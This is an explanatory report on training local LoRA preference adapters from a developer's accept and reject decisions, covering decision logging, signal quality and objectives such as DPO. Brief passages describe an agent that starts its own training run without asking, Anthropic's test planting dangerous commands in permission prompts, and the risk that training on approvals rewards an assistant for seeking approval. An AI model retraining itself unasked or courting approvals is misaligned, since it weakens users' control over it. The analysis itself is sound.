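# Training a local adapter from a user's own accept and reject decisions

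## What a local preference adapter is and how the training loop works

A local preference adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user's own computer trains from the user's decisions to accept or reject what an AI assistant proposes. The adapter shifts a language model's behaviour toward that person's habits while the model's original weights stay the same. Most assistants have no such adapter. As Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), the models on today's phones have identical weights for every user and do not learn from the messages and emails stored beside them.

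Suppose a developer writes code with an assistant that runs on their laptop. The developer asks it to fix a login function that crashes on an empty password, and the assistant responds with a diff, which shows the lines it would delete and add. The file changes only if the developer accepts the diff. Over a few weeks, the developer tends to accept short edits that touch one function and reject edits that also rename variables or add a new library. Without training on these decisions, the assistant still proposes the same sprawling edits in week six as in week one.

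### Once round the loop

A training loop on the laptop would use that pattern. Each time the developer accepts or rejects an edit the assistant proposes, a program records the request, the edit and the verdict in a file called the decision log. At night, while the laptop charges, a training program reads the log and trains an adapter to make edits like the accepted ones more probable and edits like the rejected ones less probable. The new adapter must pass a fixed set of checks, the update test, before it replaces the one in use. If it passes, the developer has a slightly different assistant the next morning. If it fails, the old adapter stays in use and the log keeps growing. Once an adapter is in use, it influences every proposal, so each new batch of decisions concerns edits that earlier decisions helped to shape.

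SiliconDev, a coding application for Apple computers that anyone can install, has the logging and training parts of this loop. According to its documentation page *Fine-Tuning*, each time the user approves or rejects a diff, the application adds an entry to a file on the user's disk. The entry records the prompt, the chosen text, the rejected text and the name of the source file. A counter shows how many entries the file has. Training starts when the user presses a button, not overnight, and the application adds the finished adapter to its list of models.

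Symbio, a hobbyist agent for Macs, learns from corrections typed in conversation rather than from accept and reject clicks. When enough corrections have accumulated (five, in its documentation's example), Symbio trains a new adapter, runs it against a fixed test set and goes back to the previous adapter if the results got worse. With the default settings, the model can also start a training run itself mid-conversation, without asking. The main gain reported in the documentation, from 10 to 26 successes out of 45, comes from an agent practising in an unfamiliar environment with no human feedback, so it isn't evidence about learning from a person's decisions.

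### Weights, freezing and the product BA

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most of the calculation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights, and a "3-billion-parameter" model has about 3 billion of them. Training a model means running examples through it, working out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would improve the output, adjusting the weight slightly in that direction, and repeating this thousands of times.

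Freezing a weight means keeping its value fixed during training, though the model still uses it in every calculation. Freezing mainly saves memory. Each weight being trained needs three extra numbers stored with it, as Geyko and colleagues explain: a gradient, which records the direction to nudge the weight, and two values that the training algorithm keeps from step to step. Training all the weights of a model with several billion parameters therefore takes several times the memory of running it, which rules out most laptops and every phone. If the base model, meaning the language model as shipped, stays frozen, switching the adapter off also restores the original assistant exactly.

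Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to train something useful while the base model stays frozen. For a chosen weight matrix W it adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. *Small Is Enough* (2026), a paper on rewriting AI-edited text in a user's own style, gives the formula as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, then B has 2,048 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 2,048 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W entry by entry. The rank, r, is usually small, and SiliconDev's three presets use 4, 8 and 16. The fixed setting α controls how strongly the update counts. When α is 32 and r is 16, the factor α/r is 2. Many descriptions include this factor in B and write W + BA.

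Training the adapter takes fewer resources than full training because it adjusts far fewer numbers. The matrix W holds 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 weights, all frozen. At rank 16, A and B each hold 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, one for every 64 in W. This also limits what the adapter can learn. The input to W is a list of 2,048 numbers, which A reduces to 16 and B expands back to 2,048. Whatever the adapter learns at this matrix has to pass through those 16 numbers, whereas full training could change W in any way. A preference for short edits probably fits within this limit, but a programming language that the base model has never seen may not.

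Training normally starts with every entry of B at zero, so BA is also zero and the assistant behaves exactly like the base model on the first training step.

A model contains many such matrices, and the adapter's builder chooses how many to adapt. In *Heirloom*, a study of moving personal adapters from one base model to its successor, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) put rank-16 updates on all the main matrices of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights. The adapter had 17.4 million numbers and took up 35 megabytes, about 1 percent of the base model's size. Geyko and colleagues used rank 8 on only two matrices in each of their model's 36 layers. Either way, many adapters can share one base model, and a laptop could keep last month's adapter alongside this month's with very little extra disk space.

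### Preference tuning, the reference model and the log-ratio

LoRA limits which parameters training can change, but how they change depends on the training objective. The simplest kind of fine-tuning shows the model examples of good output and makes them more probable. *Small Is Enough* trains its per-user adapters this way, on text that the user wrote. This method can't use a rejected edit, because it is an example of what the developer did not want. Preference tuning uses both kinds of example, raising the probability of preferred outputs and lowering the probability of dispreferred ones.

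Preference tuning needs a measure of how far training has moved an edit's probability. A model calculates that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the edit's tokens, so the result is tiny. An edit of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Raw values like this mostly reflect how long an edit is and how conventional its wording is, so they are a poor measure of what training has done. Preference tuning therefore compares the model in training with a frozen reference model. For a local adapter, the reference model is usually the base model with the adapter switched off, so the laptop does not have to hold a second model. It can run the same frozen weights twice, once with BA added and once without.

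The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. It is zero if training has not changed the output's probability, positive if training has made the output more likely, and negative if training has made it less likely.

Suppose the developer rejects a long fix for the login function, asks again, and accepts a short one. The probabilities below are far larger than real ones, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

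| Proposed edit | Reference model | Model in training | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short edit (accepted) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| Sprawling edit (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Training took the short edit from half as likely as the sprawling one to one and a half times as likely, tripling the ratio of their probabilities. The gap between the two log-ratios, 0.41 − (−0.69) = 1.10, is the natural logarithm of 3. A training objective can widen this gap regardless of how probable either edit was to begin with.

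Small changes in token probability add up over a long output. If training raises the average probability of each token in the 200-token edit from 0.90 to 0.91, the log-ratio of the whole edit is about 2.2, and the edit has become nine times as likely. This is one reason to compare the adapted model with the reference model throughout training. The base model's weights hold its general competence, including its ability to write code that runs. If training on a few hundred logged edits moves the adapted model far from the base, its behavior may also have changed on requests that the log never covered.

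### Central training, local training and stored notes

People use the phrase "learns from its user" for three different arrangements. In central training, a company gathers feedback from many users, trains one model on its own servers and gives everybody the result. The company behind the code editor Cursor does this with accept and reject decisions on its suggestions. The developer who prefers short edits would supply only a tiny share of that feedback, and the model would move toward what users accept on average. Companies differ in how much user data they use for central training. Engadget's *How to run a local AI chatbot on your iPhone* advises readers to assume that whatever they type into a proprietary chatbot will help train future models unless they opt out in the settings. Apple says it uses neither private personal data nor user interactions to train its foundation models.

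Stored notes involve no training. The assistant keeps text about the user and adds some or all of it to the prompt with each request. An Engadget writer reports that ChatGPT, using its memory feature, mentions the writer's 1993 Fender Stratocaster when they discuss guitars. The developer's note might be "prefers edits that touch one function; no new libraries", and the developer could open the file and correct it.

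Local training changes a model's weights, as central training does, but the feedback comes from one person and the changed weights stay on that person's machine. *Deep Personalization* (2026), a paper on assistants that watch the user's screen and offer help unprompted, builds two personalized versions for the same task. One keeps a memory of at most 50 bullet points and revises it after wrong predictions, leaving the weights unchanged. The other trains a separate rank-32 adapter for each persona in the experiment. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), which trains agents on their own mistakes, observes that lessons stored as text remain readable to people and carry over to other families of models. Lessons stored in an adapter take up none of the limited space in the prompt, but they work only with the model they were trained on. A system can also use both, and Geyko and colleagues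 found that adapters improved benchmark scores beyond what retrieving past records into the prompt had achieved.

Some systems fall between these arrangements. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that improves from a user's repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback, so its learning is as personal as in the developer's loop. But the training runs on a server that the user's device connects to over the network, so the user loses control of the data unless they also control that server.

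### Where local training stands in late 2026

Adapters are already common, but nearly all commercial ones come from a vendor or an app developer, and everyone who uses a feature gets the same one. Google evaluates each new version of Gemini Nano, its model for Android phones, and then decides whether particular features need their own LoRA adapters, according to the Android Developers Blog (2025). Microsoft lets developers submit a fine-tuning job for Phi Silica, the small model built into Windows, and download the adapter after 45 to 60 minutes.

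Apple used to let developers train adapters in a similar way but has since ended support. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for training adapters of about 160 megabytes for the language model on iPhones and Macs, one for each version of that model. The page now carries a notice that the toolkit does not work with version 27 of the operating systems or later. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked for an update and got the reply that support for adapters had ended with version 27. Apple still makes adapters for its own use, for instance for photo editing on a server-based image model.

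Personal adapters trained on the device exist mostly in research. Geyko and colleagues carried out complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro, and Chen and colleagues trained adapters on two Android phones. Both teams used benchmark histories assembled by other researchers, such as product reviews with star ratings. Neither recorded what a person accepted while using an assistant. The research system closest to the developer's loop is SoulMate, a chip from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. As Cohen reports in *The world’s first AI ‘SoulMate’ learns and adapts to you in real-time*, it runs a 1-billion-parameter model, stores feedback in a 4-megabyte buffer, and updates a LoRA adapter with accepted responses as wins and rejected ones as losses. The reported results cover power and speed, along with a demonstration in which the model's style changed in response to a user's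 reactions. They don't measure whether the changed responses served anyone better. A faculty-led startup plans to sell the technology around 2027.

Small projects are already attempting local training on existing desktop computers. They include SiliconDev, Symbio and CodeAssist, a coding tutor for practice problems. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes how the tutor records every edit and keystroke on the user's machine as training data. No mainstream consumer product that trains locally on its user's accept and reject decisions had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026, though a minor release could have escaped notice. Any estimate of how the developer's loop would perform over months of real work has to rely on benchmark histories and on models that companies trained centrally.

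## Recording decisions and judging what each one means

The training program on the developer's laptop learns only from the decision log. A click on "accept" shows that the developer let an edit into the file, but not that they read it, liked it or kept it, so the log has to record more than the click. The evidence on how to interpret these decisions comes from company telemetry, public code repositories and one experiment with paid testers, and none of it comes from a personal adapter's log.

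### What to store

For the short login fix that the developer accepted, a usable entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | "Fix the crash on an empty password", with the source file and earlier messages | Training recalculates the proposal's probability from the same input |
| Exact proposal | The full diff as the model wrote it | Preference tuning works on whole outputs |
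| Adapter version | Base model plus adapter 14 | Identifies the model that made the proposal |
| Decision and its source | Accepted, by a click | Separates a person's choice from an automatic rule |
| Time taken | 11 seconds | Exposes approvals too fast to involve reading |
| Later edits | The developer replaced one error message | Supplies a version the developer liked better |
| Survival | In that evening's commit, unchanged two weeks later | Catches edits that the developer accepted and later removed |

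The log has to store the exact prompt and proposal. If it keeps the one-line request but drops the source file that went with it, the program computes the proposal's log-ratio under a different prompt from the one the model answered.

The time a user takes to decide is useful mainly when it is short. Nobody can read a 60-line diff in half a second, but a user who takes 40 seconds could be reading carefully or answering the phone. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used telemetry from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, to try to predict how long programmers would spend checking a suggestion. Their best model explained 13 percent of the variation.

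SiliconDev logs each decision at a good moment, when the complete proposal is on the user's screen. SiliconDev's *Code Workspace* explains that the agent presents each file edit as a diff and writes the file only after the user approves. But SiliconDev stores only the prompt, the two texts, the file name and the name of the tool that made the edit. The format has no field for the time, the adapter in use, the user's later changes or whether the edit lasted.

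It also has two text slots, chosen and rejected, but a single verdict fills only one. SiliconDev's documentation does not specify what fills the other. Using the old code, an obvious choice, would make every rejected diff train the model to leave the file alone, even when the developer wanted a shorter fix.

Anthropic documents a fuller record of decisions for its coding agent, Claude Code. Each decision event has a timestamp and identifiers that link it to the user's prompt and the proposed action. A source field separates the user's own choices from those made by a settings rule or an automatic script. It also separates temporary approvals from permanent ones, and explicit rejections from interruptions. Optional traces measure how long each action waited for permission. By default, the events omit the text of prompts and the details of actions, so they can be used to count decisions but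 not to train an adapter.

### What the signals support

An explicit accept is evidence only that the developer preferred this edit to no edit. They saw one proposal, so the click doesn't rank it against alternatives. Accept clicks also favour short proposals. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from the Copilot telemetry, then gave it correct solutions to 164 Python problems, each cut off at every possible length. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems. In at least 40, the first token alone scored highest. A fragment is easy to accept because it contains little that could be wrong. Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would explain part of the effect. Still, a developer who accepts short edits may want short edits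 or may just find fewer faults in them, and accept clicks alone can't show which.

An explicit reject doesn't show why the user rejected the edit. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of developers' replies to the automated code reviewer CodeRabbit, uses one label for two different cases: the review was wrong, or the developer had other preferences and intentions. The difference matters a lot for a personal adapter, which should learn that a developer dislikes sprawling edits but should learn nothing when the developer rejects a good edit because they were about to delete the whole file.

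*The Verification Horizon* (2026) extracts feedback from senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant and records both whether each reaction was positive or negative and whether it was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly and the engineer complained anyway, the entry is marked negative and unreasonable. A local assistant could instead offer a one-key menu of reasons after each rejection, though this would add another interruption.

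Ignored proposals are weak evidence of what the user prefers, but logging software often counts them as rejections. Copilot's telemetry records a rejection when the user keeps typing past a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified version of Continue, a code-completion plugin, that reports a rejection if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The user may have been reading documentation or thinking. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing at each one. A model predicted acceptance with 62 percent accuracy without those labels and 84 percent with them. Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion therefore depends in large part on what they are doing at that moment, which an ordinary log doesn't capture.

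Asking for another version (regenerating) hints at dissatisfaction, but people also do it out of curiosity or to have a choice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models improved repeatedly in live use, tested many user signals, including regeneration and emoji reactions. Its team eventually selected training examples using only the predicted chances that the user would continue the conversation and would give a thumbs up, because those two signals performed reliably.

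A regeneration is more useful when the developer accepts the second version, because the log then holds a worse and a better answer to the same request. This applies only if the request has not changed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) separates messages in which the user objects to an agent's work from messages that give the next step or add information the agent could not have had. A developer who writes "Keep it to the one function" is objecting to the edit. "Guest accounts are allowed an empty password" adds information, so the first edit may have been a sensible answer to the original request.

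Follow-up messages of this kind are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who opted in to publishing their coding-agent logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent. An interruption often comes before the agent has finished a proposal, so it belongs in a different column from a reject.

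An accepted edit that the developer then changes is probably the most useful entry in the log, because it gives two complete answers to one request and the developer wrote the better one. The program should compare the two versions soon after the accept, since a change made three days later may reflect a new requirement. It should also ignore differences in whitespace, since an automatic formatter may have moved the brackets.

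Undoing an accepted edit is almost the same as withdrawing the accept, if the undo affects only that edit. According to SiliconDev's *Changelog*, the application creates a checkpoint for every AI edit and lets the user roll back to any of them. A rollback across five edits removes all five, even though only the last one may have been bad. SiliconDev already has what it needs to distinguish undoing one edit from rolling back several, but its training record has no field that an undo could update.

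### How long accepted code lasts

Checking whether code survives takes longer than recording a click. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, a saved snapshot of the project. Developers decided not to commit most of the rest, about 30 percent of the total. A log that stops at the accept click could miss many later rejections.

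But people also keep code they haven't examined. When the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65.0 percent of its output survived, compared with 55.9 percent when the person and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. The code that survived more often also had more security problems. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines in the commits written almost wholly by agents and 0.15 in the shared commits.

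Evidence arrives slowly after the commit. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests (sets of changes proposed to a project) for at least five months each. Among lines that were eventually changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days. A change is also weak evidence of a fault, because 35.6 percent of the commits that modified agents' code fixed bugs, while 38.3 percent made improvements or added features.

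In a follow-up, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, varied nine measurement choices on the same lines. For one agent, Devin, the choices decided whether its code seemed to be changed sooner than human code. Three of their findings carry over to a personal log:

- Software that tracks a line by its number loses it when someone inserts text above, so the log should follow the line itself.
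- Generated files and copied third-party code need to go. Including them raised the share of human lines that counted as modified from 30.1 to 50.3 percent, because regenerating a file changes every line at once.
- A few very large pull requests dominated the results when every line counted equally. One accepted 2,000-line diff is one decision, and the log should count it once.

Within 14 days of merging, people had changed 8.3 percent of the lines written by developer-supervised agents and 9.6 percent of the lines written by humans. A two-week check on the developer's laptop would catch little beyond edits they quickly regretted, but that is enough for a preference log. If the check waited months for stronger evidence, the adapter would learn from habits the developer may have dropped.

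### Proposals missing from the log

The log has verdicts only on what the assistant showed, and most assistants show a selection. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains its completion model to stay silent when acceptance is unlikely. In the simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

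0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show one only when p is above 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two changes, 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, gives almost exactly the same number of accepted suggestions as before, if the number of opportunities stayed the same. On that assumption, users gained fewer interruptions and hardly any additional useful code.

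Mozannar and colleagues measured what such filtering hides by applying a filter to suggestions that programmers had already accepted or rejected. The filter could remove 52.9 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3 percent of those it removed. They had accepted the other 8.7 percent, which in live use would never have been shown or logged. By direct arithmetic, the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5 percent to about 38 percent, although no suggestion had improved. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6 percent, which they expect to be an overestimate.

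A personal adapter filters edits in the same way. Suppose 40 of the assistant's first 100 edits are sweeping and the developer rejects 30 of them. Six weeks later, training has cut sweeping edits to 4 in 100. By then the developer may have started a large refactoring for which sweeping edits are right, but the log has almost no recent evidence about them. The acceptance rate can still look excellent because the developer is judging a narrower range of edits.

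Recording the adapter version at least makes this visible. Cursor also needs to track versions because its training method is valid only for suggestions sampled from the model it is updating. The company therefore releases a new version and collects fresh decisions every 1.5 to 2 hours, from more than 400 million requests a day. One developer produces perhaps a few dozen decisions a day, so a local log will always mix decisions about several adapters. A partial remedy is to generate a small random share of proposals with the adapter switched off and mark them in the log. The developer sees a few worse edits, but the log keeps some evidence about edits the adapter no longer proposes.

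### Approvals without attention

The clearest figures on inattention come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, the requests Claude Code makes before an action such as running a command, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93 percent and described users who gradually stop paying close attention.

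A high approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are. To separate good judgement from habit, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

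Anthropic published these results to support its move to replace most manual approvals with an automatic classifier by default, which gave it an interest in manual review looking weak. The same article reports that the classifier blocked 89 percent of the planted commands. The testers also had little to lose from a bad approval, and developers protecting their own files may check more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Each tester met only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares testers who met it early with others who met it late, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group. These limitations are unlikely to account for the overall result, because real users would need to be several times as attentive as the testers before an approval became good evidence that someone had read the command.

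Many approvals involve no new decision by the user. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. If a log marks the resulting actions as accepted without recording whether the user or a setting approved them, hundreds of automatic approvals will look like the user's own decisions.

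### How much a decision can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a yes-or-no decision can convey. If users approve a share p of proposals, each decision carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an answer that is always yes carries none.

| Decision | Accepted / rejected | Ceiling per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | 97 / 3 | 0.19 bits |
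| Copilot suggestions in Mozannar and colleagues' data | 21 / 79 | 0.75 bits |
| Plans in Claude Code | 61 / 39 | 0.96 bits |

About five permission decisions carry as much information as one decision about a plan can carry at most. Most of the information in permission decisions comes from rejections. In 1,000 permission decisions, the 30 rejections carry about 152 bits in total, and the 970 approvals carry about 43.

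These are upper limits, because the formula counts noise as information. If a developer accepted or rejected edits by tossing a coin, the formula would count one full bit per decision, but the adapter would learn nothing useful. The Copilot figure includes noise because it counts every suggestion that a programmer typed past as a rejection.

For permission prompts, the tester study gives a rough idea of how far the useful part falls below the ceiling. Suppose users refuse 3 percent of harmless commands and 13.6 percent of dangerous ones. These numbers come from different groups of people, so this is only an illustration. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or 0.89. If 1 percent of all commands are dangerous, about 0.9 percent of approved commands are, so an approval barely changes the estimate.

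If the testers' clicks had gone into a decision log, the log would have recorded 910 of the 1,053 planted commands as accepted examples. Preference tuning would then have made similar commands more probable. Correcting for unbalanced labels during training changes how much each label counts, but it doesn't fix wrong labels. A longer session doesn't help either, because at the late-session rate about 95 of every 100 planted commands would be logged as good examples.

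### Which decisions to train on

These findings support an order of trust more firmly than they support exact weights. A reasonable starting policy for the developer's log would be:

| Log entry | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Accepted, then rewritten by the developer for the same purpose | Full weight, as a pair with the developer's version preferred |
| Rejected, then replaced by a version the developer accepted, with no new information in between | Full weight, as a pair |
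| Accepted after enough time to read it, and still there at the next commit | Full weight, as a good example |
| Accepted, then undone on its own within minutes | Full weight, as a bad example |
| Rejected without a reason or a replacement | Reduced weight, as a bad example |
| Accepted too fast to read, or late in a long run of approvals | Reduced weight, or none |
| Ignored, interrupted, or removed in a rollback with other edits | None |
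| Approved by a rule or setting | None |
| Permission prompts | None |

The reading-time threshold should depend on the length of the diff and the developer's usual reading pace, which can be estimated from the log after a week or two. Entries should also count only after the next commit. This delays training by at most a day for someone who commits daily, and it identifies edits that the developer accepted only to try them out.

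Decisions about plans are among the most useful to record. A 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, and their objections often concern scope or approach, a kind of preference an adapter could learn. The log should keep the revised plan next to the rejected one, since the user may have objected to only one step. SiliconDev has a planner mode where the user approves a plan before work begins, but its documentation describes preference logging only for diffs.

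Permission prompts would make poor labels of taste even if users read every one, because the user is deciding whether a command may run. A developer approves a test command because it is harmless and the work can't continue without it, and would have approved three other ways of running the tests just as readily. Refusals are rarer and more informative, but they mostly concern risk, and a fixed rule that blocks the command serves the user better than an adapter that is somewhat less likely to propose it. Training on approvals would also reward the assistant for making requests that users approve, which is a concern for the user's control over it as well as for the quality of the data. The developer's program can keep permission decisions in a separate file for security review and exclude that file from the nightly training run.

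## Choosing a training objective for accept and reject data

Once the program has picked the log entries it can trust, it needs a training objective, which is a formula that turns each entry into a number called the loss. Training adjusts the adapter to reduce the loss. Objectives range from the simplest, which uses only accepted outputs, to the most demanding, which needs a constant supply of new decisions. Most of the evidence for choosing between them comes from public preference datasets, benchmark histories and simulated users. The only evidence from live clicks comes from two companies, each of which trained a shared model on the behaviour of many people.

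In the formulas below, x is the request with its context, y is an output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives y, and s is the log-ratio of y. The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

### Supervised training on accepted outputs

Supervised training makes each accepted output more probable. The loss for one example is

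L = −log π(y|x)

Supervised fine-tuning on accepted outputs needs no rejections, pairs or reference model. Backpropagate is a tool for training models on one consumer graphics card, and its guide, *Preference tuning (ORPO / SimPO / KTO)*, recommends starting with this method.

Training on accepted edits alone is weak here because the assistant wrote those edits itself. If the developer accepted edits at random, the accepted ones would be a fair sample of what the model already writes, and the training updates would cancel out on average. The adapter can learn only from the difference between what the assistant proposes and what the developer accepts. Suppose half the proposed edits are short, and the developer accepts 90 percent of the short ones and 50 percent of the long ones. Short edits then make up 45 of every 70 accepted edits, or 64 percent. An adapter that copied this mix exactly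 would propose 64 percent short edits, and a second round of decisions and training would raise the share to 76 percent. The adapter therefore learns the preference slowly, and it learns almost nothing from a developer who accepts nearly everything.

Edits that the developer rewrote are better training material because they contain changes the model did not produce. But *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for supervised training that includes an error that more data doesn't remove. The error is larger when users stop editing before they reach the version they would ideally have. If the developer fixes only the worst fault in each edit, the adapter learns to write half-corrected edits.

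### DPO and the missing half of the pair

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from a better and a worse output for the same request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for one pair as

L = −log σ(β(s₊ − s₋))

where s₊ is the log-ratio of the preferred output and s₋ that of the other one. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. For the short and sprawling login fixes, whose log-ratios were 0.41 and −0.69, the gap is 1.10 and the loss is −log σ(0.11), or 0.640. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.693.

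Each training step pushes the preferred output's score up and the other output's score down. The strength of the push depends on σ(β(s₋ − s₊)), which is 0.47 for this pair. This value approaches 1 when the model scores the other output much higher, and 0 when it scores the preferred output much higher.

The derivation shows why DPO needs two outputs. Rafailov and colleagues assume that each output has a hidden reward R(x, y), which measures how much the user likes it, and that the chance of preferring one output to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. They also assume that training should maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, equal to β times the average log-ratio of the model's outputs. The best model under these assumptions gives each output the probability

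π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) is the number that makes all the probabilities for request x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = βs + β log Z(x)

Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every output the model could write. But it depends only on the request, so subtracting the rewards of two outputs for the same request cancels it and leaves β(s₊ − s₋), the quantity in the DPO loss. A lone accept has only one reward, βs + β log Z(x), so the unknown term remains, and DPO can't use the accept without a second output for the same request.

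Pairing an accepted edit for one request with a rejected edit for another doesn't solve the problem. Suppose β is 1, every good edit has a reward of 2 and every bad edit has a reward of 0. The reference model writes the good edit 90 percent of the time on an easy request and 10 percent of the time on a hard one. The best model would then look like this:

| Request | Edit | Reference probability | Best model's probability | Log-ratio |
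|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 0.90 | 0.985 | +0.09 |
| Easy | Bad | 0.10 | 0.015 | −1.91 |
| Hard | Good | 0.10 | 0.451 | +1.51 |
| Hard | Bad | 0.90 | 0.549 | −0.49 |

Within each request, the two log-ratios differ by 2.00, which matches the difference in reward. The log-ratios of the good edit for the easy request and the bad edit for the hard one differ by only 0.58, although their rewards also differ by 2. If DPO compared those two edits, it would keep training this model even though it is already ideal. The easy edit's log-ratio can't rise much because its probability can't exceed 1, so DPO would have to widen the gap by pushing the hard request's edit down much further than its reward justifies.

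Backpropagate's tool offers two other objectives for pairs, but it drops any row that doesn't have both a chosen and a rejected output. It would therefore have no training data if a log contained a thousand accept or reject decisions but no pairs.

### Where real pairs come from

The developer's log produces some pairs when the developer rejects an edit, asks again and accepts the second attempt. The model writes the second edit from a longer prompt, which includes the first edit and perhaps a complaint about it. Z(x) cancels only if both log-ratios use the same prompt, so the program should calculate both from the original request.

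The developer can also rewrite a draft, making the rewrite the preferred output and the draft the rejected one. DPO normally assumes that a model wrote both outputs. Misra and colleagues show that its preference assumption still holds for rewrites if users are more likely, by a fixed mathematical proportion, to edit toward outputs they like than away from them. This condition is plausible when the developer rewrites a draft for reasons of taste, but less so when the reason is that the project has changed.

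Small rewrites make especially clean preference pairs. If two versions begin with the same 50 tokens, their log-ratios over those tokens are identical and cancel in DPO's subtraction, so training concentrates on the part that changed. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment in which annotators marked the parts of a response they disliked and explained why, and a model rewrote those parts one at a time. Training on pairs of successive versions worked better than training on ordinary A/B rankings or complete rewrites.

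A program can also generate pairs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) takes several candidate solutions to a programming problem and pairs one that passes the tests with one that fails. The developer's laptop could do the same overnight, but the adapter would learn which code works rather than which code this developer likes.

Even with real pairs, DPO has a gap in its loss: only the difference between the log-ratios matters. Log-ratios of +6 and −5 give the same loss as −5 and −16, although in the second case the adapter has made the edit the developer liked about 150 times less likely. A common remedy adds the supervised loss for the preferred output:

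L = −log σ(β(s₊ − s₋)) − λ log π(y₊|x)

The setting λ controls how much the second term counts.

Misra and colleagues compared these options on summaries and emails. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts, and a larger model edited them while simulating a user with hidden preferences. A "thorough" user applied every preference in each edit, while a "partial" user applied only some. They trained each adapted model on one kind of user, then tested it with the thorough user on 200 new tasks. Scores measure the remaining editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

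| Training | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus supervised | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

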